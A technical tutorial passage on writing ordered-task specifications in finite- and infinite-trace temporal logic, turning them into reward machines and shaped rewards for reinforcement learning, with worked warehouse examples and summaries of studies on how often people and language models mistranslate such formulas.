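LTL and LTLf formulas use the same symbols, but LTL formulas describe infinite traces and LTLf formulas describe finite ones. The difference matters most at the end of a run. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, gives the example of a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, the LTLf formula G(w → F e) is enough, where w means she wants to eat and e means she is eating. In LTL the trace never ends,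 so the formula needs an extra event for melting and three clauses, which require that the ice cream eventually melts, that it stays melted, and that she eats before it melts. The same applies to a warehouse that must ship every inspected item by closing time.

Finite traces also need a second version of "next". X φ is false at the last step because no next step exists. The weak next operator, written here as X′ φ, is true there.

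### Five readings of "a, then b"

The next table shows whether each of five formulas holds on the traces from the start of this section and on one more, abb, in which the agent inspects once and ships twice. Inspecting and shipping never happen at the same step because the scanner and the dock are in different places.

| Requirement | Formula | ab | ba | bab | a | empty | abb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
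| Both happen | F a ∧ F b | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Some b follows an a | F(a ∧ F b) | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| No b before the first a, and b happens | (¬b U a) ∧ F b | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| No b before the first a | ¬b W a | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A new a before every b | (¬b W a) ∧ G(b → X′(¬b W a)) | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

(The empty trace may have no steps at all, which *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) allows, or only steps at which nothing happens. The answers are the same.)

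All five formulas accept ab, so a designer who tests only the correct run can't tell which one they have written. The first ignores order completely. The second is the definition that worked for the corridor, where bab could not happen, but it accepts bab in a warehouse that stays open.

A designer who notices the problem may try to repair the second formula by adding an "until", for example

$$\neg a \;U\; (a \wedge F\,b).$$

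This is equivalent to F(a ∧ F b), although it looks stricter. If any a in the trace has a b after it, the first a does too, because it comes no later. No a occurs before the first one, so the new clause holds automatically and bab still passes. The clause forbids early inspections, but it should forbid early shipments. Changing ¬a to ¬b gives ¬b U (a ∧ F b), which is equivalent to the formula in the third row.

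The stricter formula isn't always the right one. In the bridge task, entering the factory without wood has no effect. But if w, i and f stand for wood, iron and factory, an agent that does this permanently violates (¬f U w) ∧ (¬f U i) ∧ F f. The formula F(w ∧ F f) ∧ F(i ∧ F f) only requires a factory visit after each material. This still guarantees a visit after both, because one must follow whichever material comes last. The choice depends on whether doing the later step early causes damage that repeating it cannot repair.

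Only the fifth formula rejects abb. Its first part forbids shipping before the first inspection, and its second part restarts that ban after each shipment. On finite traces, the formula needs the weak next operator. With the ordinary X, it would reject even ab, because X requires a next step and the trace ends with the shipment.

Even the fifth formula may not be what the designer wants. An agent that inspects two items and then ships both produces aabb, which the formula rejects although both items were inspected. To allow batches, a formula must count the items inspected but not yet shipped. A longer formula can do this if a cart holds at most five items. Without a limit, no LTL formula can, because each can distinguish only finitely many situations. Parac and Ardon also list counting among the things that reward machines cannot capture.

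### Nothing out of order, and getting finished

The third and fourth rows differ only on traces where the agent never ships. This difference comes from the distinction between safety and liveness properties. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) gives the usual definitions, in which a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. In an ordered task, safety means that no step happens out of order, and liveness means that the agent eventually finishes the task.

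A run breaks a safety property at a definite step. For example, it breaks ¬b W a as soon as b occurs without an a before it, and no continuation can repair that. A run that is still going cannot have broken F b, because b, the shipment, might come at the next step. A run breaks F b only if it ends without b or continues forever without b.

The formula in the third row splits exactly along this line, since

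$$(\neg b \;U\; a) \wedge F\,b \quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad (\neg b \;W\; a) \wedge F\,b.$$

The weak version lets the agent skip the inspection only if it never ships, and F b requires it to ship. A designer who requires the shipment and bans shipping before inspection therefore doesn't have to require the inspection separately.

Each half is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that stands still forever satisfies ¬b W a, as does the agent waiting at the locked dock door in the earlier example, so if the reward depends only on that formula, standing still is an optimal policy. The agent that skips the scanner satisfies F b. Keeping the halves separate also makes failures easier to interpret. A policy that satisfies the whole task with probability 0.9 might fail by leaving a tenth of its items on the shelf or by shipping a tenth of them uninspected, and most warehouses would much prefer the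 first.

### Deadlines, margins and data

The formulas so far don't measure elapsed time. If every step takes the same time, a designer can use X to write a deadline. For example, "b within three steps of a" is G(a → (X b ∨ XX b ∨ XXX b)). This gets clumsy for a deadline of 300 steps, and it fails if the agent can choose how long to wait. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so that progress can depend on a condition such as "the clock reads at most 14". In the paper's example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger by that deadline. Timed logics add time limits to formulas instead. Signal temporal logic, for example, attaches a time window to each operator and compares measured quantities with thresholds, so it can require a robot to stay below a certain height between two given times.

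A formula can also give a score instead of true or false. In SPECTRL's scoring rule, reaching a place scores 1 minus the distance to it, and a positive score means success. "Achieve" takes the best score over the run. A sequence takes the lower of its two stages' scores, with the run split at the point that makes this result highest. A robot that comes within 0.4 of the scanner and later within 0.7 of the dock scores 0.6 and 0.3 on the two stages, so it scores 0.3 overall. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots in simulation, uses scores from signal temporal logic to compare policies with the same success rate and to pick out runs worth watching.

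Letters like a and b also carry no data, so we can't tell from the trace aab whether the scanner saw one box twice or two different boxes. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) replace the plain events of LTLf with logical statements about numbers and records. "Pick up the box" becomes a condition that the robot is within a given radius of the box, that the box has the ID H123 and that it weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate detector for each part. The full logic can be undecidable, so the paper uses only a fragment that programs can still turn into automata.

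### How often people get the formulas wrong

A formula is only useful if it means what its author intends, and people are rather bad at writing such formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody in the audience noticed. They asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas, and to judge whether a trace satisfies a formula. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues used similar questions and added LTLf.

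| Group | People | Wrong, formula to English | Wrong, English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| US logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew LTL, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| US logic students, thinking aloud, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| US embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| The same course, after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |
| UK students, LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
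| UK students, LTLf, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of an LTLf research symposium, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |

The percentages count answers, not people, and the groups had different selections of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The symposium attendees probably understood LTLf at least as well as the UK students, but they had 15 minutes during an event, while the students did the questions as homework after a lecture. Still, every group did worse at writing formulas, which a designer has to do, than at reading them.

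The most common mistake in the first study was leaving out a G. Someone who wants every inspected item to be shipped might write a → F b instead of G(a → F b). The shorter formula requires b only if a is true at the first step. If the agent doesn't start at the scanner, a is false at that step and every run satisfies the formula.

Two other mistakes concern order. Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, confused U with W when they read formulas. U requires the agent to finish a task, whereas W lets the agent abandon it. In the second study, people often wrote an F formula that correctly described the end of a trace but forgot to constrain the beginning. Fourteen people, including some symposium attendees, tried to express "red is on exactly once" with formulas like F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which allows red to have been on before. A designer who writes F(a ∧ F b) to mean "never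 ship first" makes the same mistake.

Checking somebody else's specification is harder still, because the checker has to think about every run it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Each participant saw 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case paired a capture-the-flag game on a grid with a specification in signal temporal logic, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points; guessing would give 33 per cent. Neither translating the symbols into English nor drawing the specification as a decision tree made a significant difference.

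People were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. The game was new to everybody, and professionals with time and software would presumably do better. Still, Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

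They suggest showing people example runs next to a specification, and asking which of several specifications is right rather than whether a single one is. The table of traces above does both. The trace bab satisfies F(a ∧ F b) but not (¬b U a) ∧ F b, and a person who has never seen a temporal operator can say whether bab should count. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* turns this idea into a method for learning a formula from such questions.

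### From plain English to a formula

Designers can also describe the task in English and let a language model write the formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models from 2025 on fifteen requirements from real software documents. Each model attempted each requirement five times independently, and Newcomb and Ochoa checked all 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, the share of correct formulas ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. The average of 74 per cent is close to the 72 per cent that researchers managed in the first misreading study, although the requirements here were messier than questions about coloured lights. Stronger models have since come out.

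With five attempts, each model got between 87 and 93 per cent of the requirements right at least once. But somebody then has to pick the correct formula, which people did badly in the capture-the-flag study.

The errors clustered in a few requirements, and the most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. Long sentences weren't the main cause. One short requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and the models got it right 17 per cent of the time. A typical answer permitted the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when either did. Another requirement let only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else listened. Many answers covered the talker or the listeners but not both, and 27 per cent were right.

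The word "unless" matters a good deal for ordering. "Do not ship the item unless it has been inspected" naturally expresses ¬b W a. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a case in which an older model, GPT-4o, treated an "unless" clause as a plain negation, although the clause meant that a rule held until some condition occurred.

Some newer systems skip the formula and have a language model write a reward machine. ARM-FM, a 2025 system by Castanyer and colleagues, generates the machine together with code that detects each event, which requires the environment's source code. Parac and Ardon's RM-VLM uses images instead. A language model invents the event names and writes the machine, and a second model judges from the images which events have happened.

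Parac and Ardon tested the writing step with the model Gemma-4-31B, running it ten times on each of twelve tasks. They counted a machine as correct if it accepted the same shortest successful traces, up to 15 steps long, as a machine written by an expert. The model succeeded in 114 of 120 runs. The other six produced malformed machines, for example with two possible next states for the same event. When the model was given the expert's event names, it succeeded in all 120 runs. Parac and Ardon describe this result as in line with earlier work, including ARM-FM.

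These results depended on having the model write a small machine for each part of the task and having a program combine them. When the model had to write one machine for the whole task, it failed all ten runs on each of three robot-arm tasks, one of which was simply to open a drawer and a window. All three tasks allow the steps in more than one order. This may partly explain the failures, but can't fully explain them, because the same prompt succeeded in all ten runs on the six-object task, which has eight correct orders. The failures are still a reason to test a generated machine on every order that should pass as well as on those that should fail.

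RM-VLM had an error rate of 5 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the software requirements, but its tasks were easier to translate. Most were commands such as "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box", which already name the events in order. Parac and Ardon also trained their agents with the expert-written machines, so the agents' success rates don't show how a mistranslated order would affect a policy.

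## Turning the specification into a reward with memory

A formula such as (¬b U a) ∧ F b is true or false of a whole trace, but a learning algorithm needs a reward after every step. The formula is therefore usually converted into an automaton that reads the trace one label at a time, and rewards are attached to the automaton's transitions.

### Building the automaton by hand

An automaton's state records only the part of the history that affects the rest of the task, so two histories can share a state if exactly the same continuations would complete the task from both. For "no b before the first a, and b happens", there are four cases. At the start, the continuation ab succeeds and b alone fails. Once a has happened, b alone is enough. After ab, the task is complete whatever follows, and after an early b, no continuation can complete it. The smallest automaton for this task therefore has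 four states.

| Current state | Next state after a | after b | after neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start) | inspected | failed | waiting |
| inspected | inspected | done | inspected |
| done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

A trace satisfies the formula if the automaton is in "done" when the trace ends. The trace ab takes the automaton from "waiting" to "inspected" to "done". The trace bab takes it to "failed" at the first letter, where the automaton stays.

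For the looser formula F(a ∧ F b), only one entry changes. An early shipment (b) now leaves the automaton in "waiting" instead of moving it to "failed", so it isn't penalized. No transition leads to "failed" any more, so that state can be removed, and bab ends in "done".

This matters when the early shipment is convenient. Suppose the agent carries several items, the floor stays open after a shipment, and the start, the dock and the scanner lie in a row, two cells apart. The agent earns 10 when the automaton reaches "done", and the discount factor is still 0.9. Walking through the dock to the scanner and back takes 6 steps, for a return of 5.314. Going round the dock on the way out takes 8 steps, for a return of 4.305. Under F(a ∧ F b), the best policy therefore takes the shorter route and ships an uninspected item on the way. Under the stricter formula, that route has a return of 0.

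Toro Icarte and colleagues use both kinds of task in a simulated box of bouncing coloured balls. In "red then green", the agent may touch other balls along the way, while in "red strict-then green strict-then blue" it fails if it touches any ball other than the next in the sequence.

For longer formulas, software does the construction. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, list several programs for it, including Spot and LTLf2DFA.

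### The reward machine

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward on each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a finite set of states $U$, an initial state $u_0$, a set of final states (which may be empty), a transition function $\delta_u$ and a reward function $\delta_r$. When the machine is in state $u$ and the labelling function outputs the set of events $\sigma$, the machine moves to $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$ and the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$. This is the "simple" version. In the general version, each machine state selects a reward function over environment states and actions. A designer needs this if, for example, a robot should also be penalised for the force it applies to its joints.

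In the warehouse task, the move from "inspected" to "done" gives a reward of 10, and every other move gives 0. The returns on the open floor from the earlier example are as follows.

| Behaviour | Reward for any shipment | Reward machine | Reward machine, scanner further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship directly | 6.561 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect once, then ship | 4.305 | 4.305 | 2.824 |
| Inspect forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

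Moving the scanner changes the return but not the ranking, as with the single bit of memory used earlier. The machine systematically extends that bit to track order in longer lists. For example, a machine for "A, then B, then C" counts B only once A is done.

The designer has to choose the reward for failure separately. Alechina and Logan's recipe gives 0 for ordinary moves, 1 for reaching an accepting final state and a negative reward, for example −∞, for reaching a final state that isn't accepting. If every attempt at the task carries even a small risk of failure, an infinite penalty gives every attempt an expected return of −∞, so standing still is the best policy. A finite penalty sets how much worse a wrong shipment is than no shipment, which the formula doesn't specify. If the reward for failure is 0, the two outcomes count the same, as they do in the satisfaction probability.

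A machine can also reward a task that never ends. If every shipment requires a new inspection, shipping can move the machine from "inspected" back to "waiting", with a reward of 10, instead of to "done". The agent then ships at step 8 and every 10 steps after that, for a return of 6.609. A second inspection in a row earns nothing, so the agent doesn't fall into the loop that the inspection bonus caused.

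### The product process

The agent has to know which state the machine is in. The product process supplies this by treating the pair $(s, u)$, the environment's state and the machine's state, as a single state. If the agent takes action $a$, then

$$p'\bigl((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\bigr)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } u'=\delta_u\bigl(u,L(s,a,s')\bigr)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the labelling function. All the chance is in the environment. Once the environment has moved, the labels determine the machine's next state.

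In the product, the next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the product is an ordinary MDP. A discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original environment with the machine running alongside. The agent therefore needs no memory beyond the machine's state.

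The product solves the corridor problem, where the agent had to go left from cell 2 on its first visit and right on its second. The two visits are now different states, "cell 2, waiting" and "cell 2, inspected", so a policy can assign a different action to each. Six cells and four machine states make 24 pairs, but the agent can reach only 11 of them. For example, it can never be at the scanner and still waiting to inspect.

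The argument assumes that the agent can see the environment's state and that the labels are right.

### What a finite machine cannot hold

Reward machines can represent loops, branches and interleaved sequences, but like LTL formulas they can't count without limit. Suppose a machine with $n$ states could enforce the rule "never ship more items than have been inspected". At least two of the $n + 1$ traces with $0, 1, \ldots, n$ inspections must leave it in the same state. If those two traces have $i$ and $j$ inspections, with $i < j$, the machine should allow $j$ shipments after the second but not after the first. It can't do both, because it is in the same state after each. If a cart holds at most five items, seven states are enough: one for each number of inspected items in the cart, from 0 to 5, and one for failure.

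Alechina and Logan mention two extensions that overcome this limit. Pushdown reward machines add a stack, and counting reward automata add counters. Two counters are enough to encode any problem that a Turing machine can represent. But the product then has no fixed number of states, so an agent trained with up to five items may encounter a count it has never seen.

The machine's size is the more common obstacle. In the six-object task from RM-VLM, where the agent visits two red, two blue and two green objects, a machine for one fixed order needs 7 states (not counting any failed state). If the colours must come in order but the two objects of each colour can come in either order, it needs 10. If the agent may visit all six in any order, it needs 64, one for each possible set of visited objects, and each extra object doubles that number.

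A short formula can also require a large automaton. "Some shipment comes exactly ten steps after an inspection" is easy to write with ten copies of the "next" operator. To check it, an automaton has to remember whether an inspection took place at each of the last ten steps, which takes at least $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. Alechina and Logan give the worst case for LTLf as doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The standard construction first builds an automaton that may have several possible next states, then a second one that tracks the set of states the first could be in. Each stage can increase the number of states exponentially, which also makes the product process larger.

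Two groups responded to this by avoiding the translation. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write a small machine by hand and use temporal formulas only to detect the events that move it. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) keep the formula as a tree and mark each part true, false or open after every step. They propose the marks as a basis for exploration and reward shaping, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether agents learn better with them.

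### The missing feedback

A machine that gives a reward only for completing the task encodes the order of the steps, but it doesn't make the reward easier to find, because the learner gets no feedback along the way. If random exploration gets through each of five steps one time in ten, it gets through all five about once in 100,000 attempts.

An experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues shows how severe this problem can be even in a task with two steps. An agent had to pick up a key and open a door in a grid world, and by default it was rewarded only for opening the door. They trained one set of agents on that reward and another with a three-state machine (no key, key, door open) that attached a reward to each transition. The second set could also observe the machine's state. On a 12-by-12 grid, with five training runs each, the agents with the machine averaged a reward of 0.979 and took 27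 steps, while the others averaged 0.197 and took 926 steps. The 0.197 average and its spread are consistent with one successful run and four complete failures.

The door doesn't open without the key, so the environment already imposed the order, and the failures came from not finding the reward. The comparison changed both what the agents observed and how they were rewarded, so it can't show which change helped more. Results on smaller grids were also erratic. The two methods did equally well at 7 by 7, but the agents without the machine averaged only 0.176 at 6 by 6.

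### Potentials computed from the machine

Because a designer has the machine before training starts, a program can compute intermediate rewards from it. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose which events happen next. They calculate $v(u)$, the best discounted return obtainable from each machine state $u$, and use $\Phi(s, u) = -v(u)$ as the potential. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies of the product process unchanged.

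Their example is the coffee task. The machine starts in "no coffee", moves to "has coffee" when the agent picks some up, and ends with a reward of 1 when the agent delivers it to the office. If the agent steps on a decoration, the decoration breaks and the run ends with a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, "has coffee" has a value of 1, because delivery can happen at once in this idealised version, and "no coffee" has a value of 0.9. The potentials are the negatives of these values, −1 and −0.9, and every final state has a potential of 0. Adding $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the rewards gives the following:

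| Event | In "no coffee" | In "has coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant happens | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Picks up coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Delivers the coffee | – | 2 |
| Breaks a decoration | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so individual rewards can look wrong without changing which policy is best. Here the agent earns a small reward for doing nothing and as much as 1 for breaking a decoration, while picking up the coffee earns 0, less than waiting does. Starting in "has coffee" and counting the next reward at full weight, an agent that waits forever collects $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 1$. Breaking a decoration at once also gives 1, and delivering the coffee at once gives 2. Without shaping, these three returns are 0, 0 and 1. Shaping adds exactly 1 to each return, so the differences between the policies are unchanged.

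The same holds for an agent that waits $k$ steps and then delivers. It gets $1 - 0.9^k$ from waiting and $2 \times 0.9^k$ from delivering, for a total of $1 + 0.9^k$, compared with $0.9^k$ without shaping.

The reward for breaking things comes from the rule that all final states must have the same potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues call it unfortunate that they can't give good and bad endings different potentials. If they gave the broken decoration a potential of 2, breaking it would earn $0.9 \times 2 + 1 = 2.8$, more than delivering the coffee. A negative potential there would act as a penalty. This might well be sensible, but it would change the task by making breaking a decoration worse than waiting forever, when the two are equal under the original reward.

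Flipping the sign would have removed the odd appearance. With $\Phi = +v$, the reward is −0.09 or −0.1 for each step of waiting, −0.9 or −1 for breaking a decoration, and 0 for delivering the coffee. From "has coffee", the returns for these three outcomes become −1, −1 and 0, so delivering the coffee still returns 1 more than either alternative. Both versions have the same optimal policies and differ only in what a learner sees before it has worked out the long-run sums.

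In the shipping machine, the same procedure gives "waiting" a potential of −9 and "inspected" a potential of −10. An agent that ships without inspecting receives a reward of 9 when it breaks the rule. Its total return, with the first reward discounted as in the earlier tables, is 8.1. Inspecting and then shipping returns 12.405, which is 4.305 more. Anyone watching the rewards during training could easily conclude that the machine encouraged violations, and would have to add up the rewards over whole runs to see that it didn't.

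In experiments, this shaping sped up ordinary learning in two grid worlds. In the box of bouncing balls, it made every method worse when agents trained on ten tasks at once, and Toro Icarte and colleagues report that it generally did not help in continuous environments. One limitation is that the potential depends only on the machine's state, so every cell of the floor has the same potential while the agent is waiting to inspect. The potential indicates that inspection is the next stage but not where the scanner is.

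### Scoring how nearly a formula holds

SPECTRL's scoring rule is what logicians call a quantitative semantics, meaning that it returns a number instead of true or false. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, wrote tasks in a language called truncated linear temporal logic and used such a score directly as the reward. A condition such as "the distance is less than 0.2" scores 0.2 minus the distance. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Eventually" takes the highest score over the run, and "always" takes the lowest. The run satisfies the formula if the final score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

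Li and colleagues tested the formula's score as a reward on a simulated arm that had to touch three goals in a fixed order while avoiding obstacles. The formula included clauses specifying that the arm must not touch the second or third goal before the first, or the third before the second. An agent trained on fixed rewards (5 for the right order, −5 for the wrong order, −2 for an obstacle) learned nothing useful, and one trained on weighted distances did much worse than the agent trained on the formula's score. Li and colleagues compared all three by the formula's score, which favours the agent trained on it. A test on a real robot, which had to put a slice of bread in a toaster and let go at the right moment, avoids that problem. The policy trained on the formula succeeded in all 10 trials, while the policy trained on a hand-tuned reward failed to learn when to open the gripper.

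Taking the minimum helps by directing learning to whatever is currently going worst, but it also makes the score sensitive to units. In the toaster task, the gripper's position runs from 0 to 100 and distances are in metres. A gripper that is 20 units off would score −20 and an arm 30 centimetres off would score −0.3, so the agent would work on the gripper and neglect the arm. Li and colleagues rescaled the conditions by hand to prevent this. Their score also arrives only at the end of a run, so it measures how close the agent came but doesn't identify which step was at fault.

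In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) give the agent a reward after every step. Their "quantitative reward monitor" is a machine with registers, which are variables that store running minimums and maximums. Each condition has a value between 0 and 1, and the reward at each step is the formula's current value multiplied by a weight. They compared this monitor with a Boolean monitor, which gives a reward only in accepting states, and with the built-in reward functions of twelve standard environments. They measured "task completion", a score between 0 and 1 for how a run ended, which the agents never saw. This score was averaged over all of training, so it also reflects how fast the agents learned.

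| Environment | Supplied reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Taxi | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments, although often by only a point or two. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in grid worlds a simple distance ignores obstacles and can lead the agent to explore the wrong areas. The supplied reward, which engineers had tuned for each environment, was the best of the three in nine environments. A graded formula still recovers much of what an all-or-nothing formula loses, particularly in continuous control. However, the results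 are little evidence of whether graded scores keep steps in order, because few of these tasks involve an order that the agent could get wrong, and task completion is itself a graded measure.

The number of states in these monitors grows only linearly with the formula, which seems to avoid the explosion described above. The growth is linear because the registers hold the history that a plain automaton would hold in its states, including whether a has happened yet. But Adalat and Belardinelli define the product process over only the environment's state and the monitor's state, without the registers. For an ordered task, an agent that sees only those two can't tell whether it has already inspected the item, so it would need to observe the registers as well.

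### When a score pays for the wrong order

A graded score can make it more rewarding for an agent to skip a sub-goal that the formula requires. In the open-floor example, where shipping ends the run, define "closeness" to a place as 1 minus a tenth of the number of steps to it. The score of F(a ∧ F b) is the highest value, over all moments in the run, of the lower of two numbers: the closeness to the scanner at that moment, and the best closeness to the dock from then on. An agent that goes straight to the dock passes within two steps of the scanner, so it scores 0.8. An agent that inspects and then ships scores 1. If the agent receives ten times its score at the end of the run, with the usual discounting, shipping directly returns $8 \times 0.9^4 = 5.249$ and inspecting first returns 4.305. The agent therefore skips the inspection, because passing near the scanner earns most of the score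 in half the time.

The stricter formula doesn't help if its ban on early shipping is graded too. "Not shipping" then scores 1 minus the closeness to the dock. That score is only 0.4 at the start, which caps the credit for any later inspection at 0.4. Inspection credit is therefore highest at the start, where the agent is three steps from the scanner and scores 0.7. Both routes end up with 0.7, and the direct one gets there sooner.

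One problem is that a value between 0 and 1 has no cut-off for success. Signed scores, like those of Li and colleagues, do have one, but averaging can hide it. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that a policy that does very well on a few runs and often violates the specification may have the highest expected score. For example, a policy that always succeeds by a margin of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.1, while one that succeeds by 1.5 half the time and fails by 0.5 the other half has an expected score of 0.5.

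Giving the agent the score as a reward at every step also creates an incentive to stop before the end. Suppose the agent has inspected the item and is waiting one cell from the dock, where the score of F(a ∧ F b) stays at 0.9. Waiting there forever earns a discounted return of 9, while shipping earns a reward of 1 and ends the run.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues encountered a milder version of this with a cart that balances a pole. The cart had to visit region A, then go to region B and stay there. Their machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. The reward favoured the right behaviour because going on to B produced a far higher total. But some of the ten training runs got stuck with the cart at A, collecting around 800 per attempt, while successful policies collected about 3,000. They then added a second machine that ended the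 attempt if the cart stayed on A's side for 300 steps in a row, and all ten runs reached around 3,000.

Adalat and Belardinelli offer a remedy for out-of-order progress. If a formula is a pure safety property, their monitor responds to a violation by fixing the reward at zero or a negative number for the rest of the run. A designer can use this by splitting the task, as before, into "no shipping before the first inspection" (¬b W a) and "ship eventually" (F b). If shipping is a yes-or-no event in the ban, an agent that ships early gets no further credit. It keeps whatever it earned before that step, so the earlier rewards must be small enough not to matter.

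### Keeping the order in the machine and the hints in the potential

A designer who wants detailed guidance without these risks can put the distances into a potential over the product process and leave the machine's reward unchanged. In "waiting", the potential is minus the number of steps to the dock by way of the scanner. In "inspected", it is minus the number of steps to the dock, and in "done" and "failed" it is 0. On the open floor, every step along the correct route then earns between 1.0 and 1.7 in shaping rewards, and a step the wrong way from the start earns −0.1. Unlike the potential computed from the machine alone, this one guides the agent to the scanner, then to the dock once the machine enters "inspected".

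The agent that ships directly now gets a return of 7.2, all of it from shaping, and the agent that inspects first gets 11.505, so the gap is still 4.305. If the distances are badly wrong, for example because a wall blocks the way, learning may slow down but the ranking won't change. The product's state must contain everything the potential depends on, including any registers.

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) builds a reward for robots and model racing cars on this pattern. The basic reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, and a collision ends the run. The potential is the sum of the scores for all the requirements, each multiplied by the scores of the more important ones. A car gets credit for smooth steering only to the extent that it is also safe and close to finishing its lap. The hierarchy ranks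 requirements by importance, not time, so it would not make a car visit one place before another. The basic reward would need a machine to do that. As in the coffee task, the guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same holds only if every final state has the same potential.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested more directly what the machine contributes. Their task was to move a cart or part of a robot into one region and later into another, without leaving a safe interval. A harder version added a deadline of 30 steps for returning to the centre after each visit. They derived the machine from a formula in signal temporal logic and added clocks for the deadline. They also graded its moves, so that a position just inside a region counts as a visit with some probability between 0 and 1 and the machine spreads its weight over several states. For comparison, they trained agents without a machine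 on the formula's running score, giving them either a window of up to 500 past observations or a neural network with its own memory.

On the easier task, agents with the machine had higher satisfaction rates in four of the five simulated environments, and in the fifth, a robot arm called Fetch, the other agents were competitive. On the task with the deadline, agents without a machine had much lower rates, while those with it reached optimal or nearly optimal rates. Bozkurt and colleagues also tried the machine with the grading switched off, so that each condition was simply true or false. The satisfaction rates barely changed. The main difference was that the agents went less far inside the regions, though they still visited them in order.

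## Training an agent on one specification

The product process is an ordinary MDP, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on it. The simplest approach treats each pair of states as a single state. Other methods use the machine's structure to practise several stages at once or to split the task into subtasks. They usually learn faster, but some of them no longer guarantee the best policy.

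### Q-learning on the product process

Q-learning keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ for every environment state $s$, machine state $u$ and action $a$. It estimates the expected discounted return if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards.

1. Put the environment and the machine in their start states.
2. Pick an action, usually the one with the highest estimate for the current pair and occasionally a random one.
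3. Take the action and observe the next environment state $s'$. Feed the labels to the machine, which moves to $u'$ and outputs a reward $r$.
4. Update the estimate for the action just taken.
5. Continue from $(s',u')$ until the run ends, then start again.

The update in step 4 is

$$q(s,u,a) \leftarrow q(s,u,a) + \alpha\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a') - q(s,u,a)\bigr),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the run has just ended, the term with $\gamma$ drops out. The only difference from standard Q-learning is that the agent also keeps track of $u$.

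If the estimates are in a table, they converge to those of an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair, but this can take a long time. The first time the agent inspects an item and then ships it, only the estimate for the last move changes. On later attempts, the reward affects the estimates for earlier moves, about one move further back each time. The table also has separate estimates for each stage, so an agent that has walked to the dock a thousand times in "waiting" has learned nothing about how to get there in "inspected", although the floor is the same.

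### Counterfactual experiences

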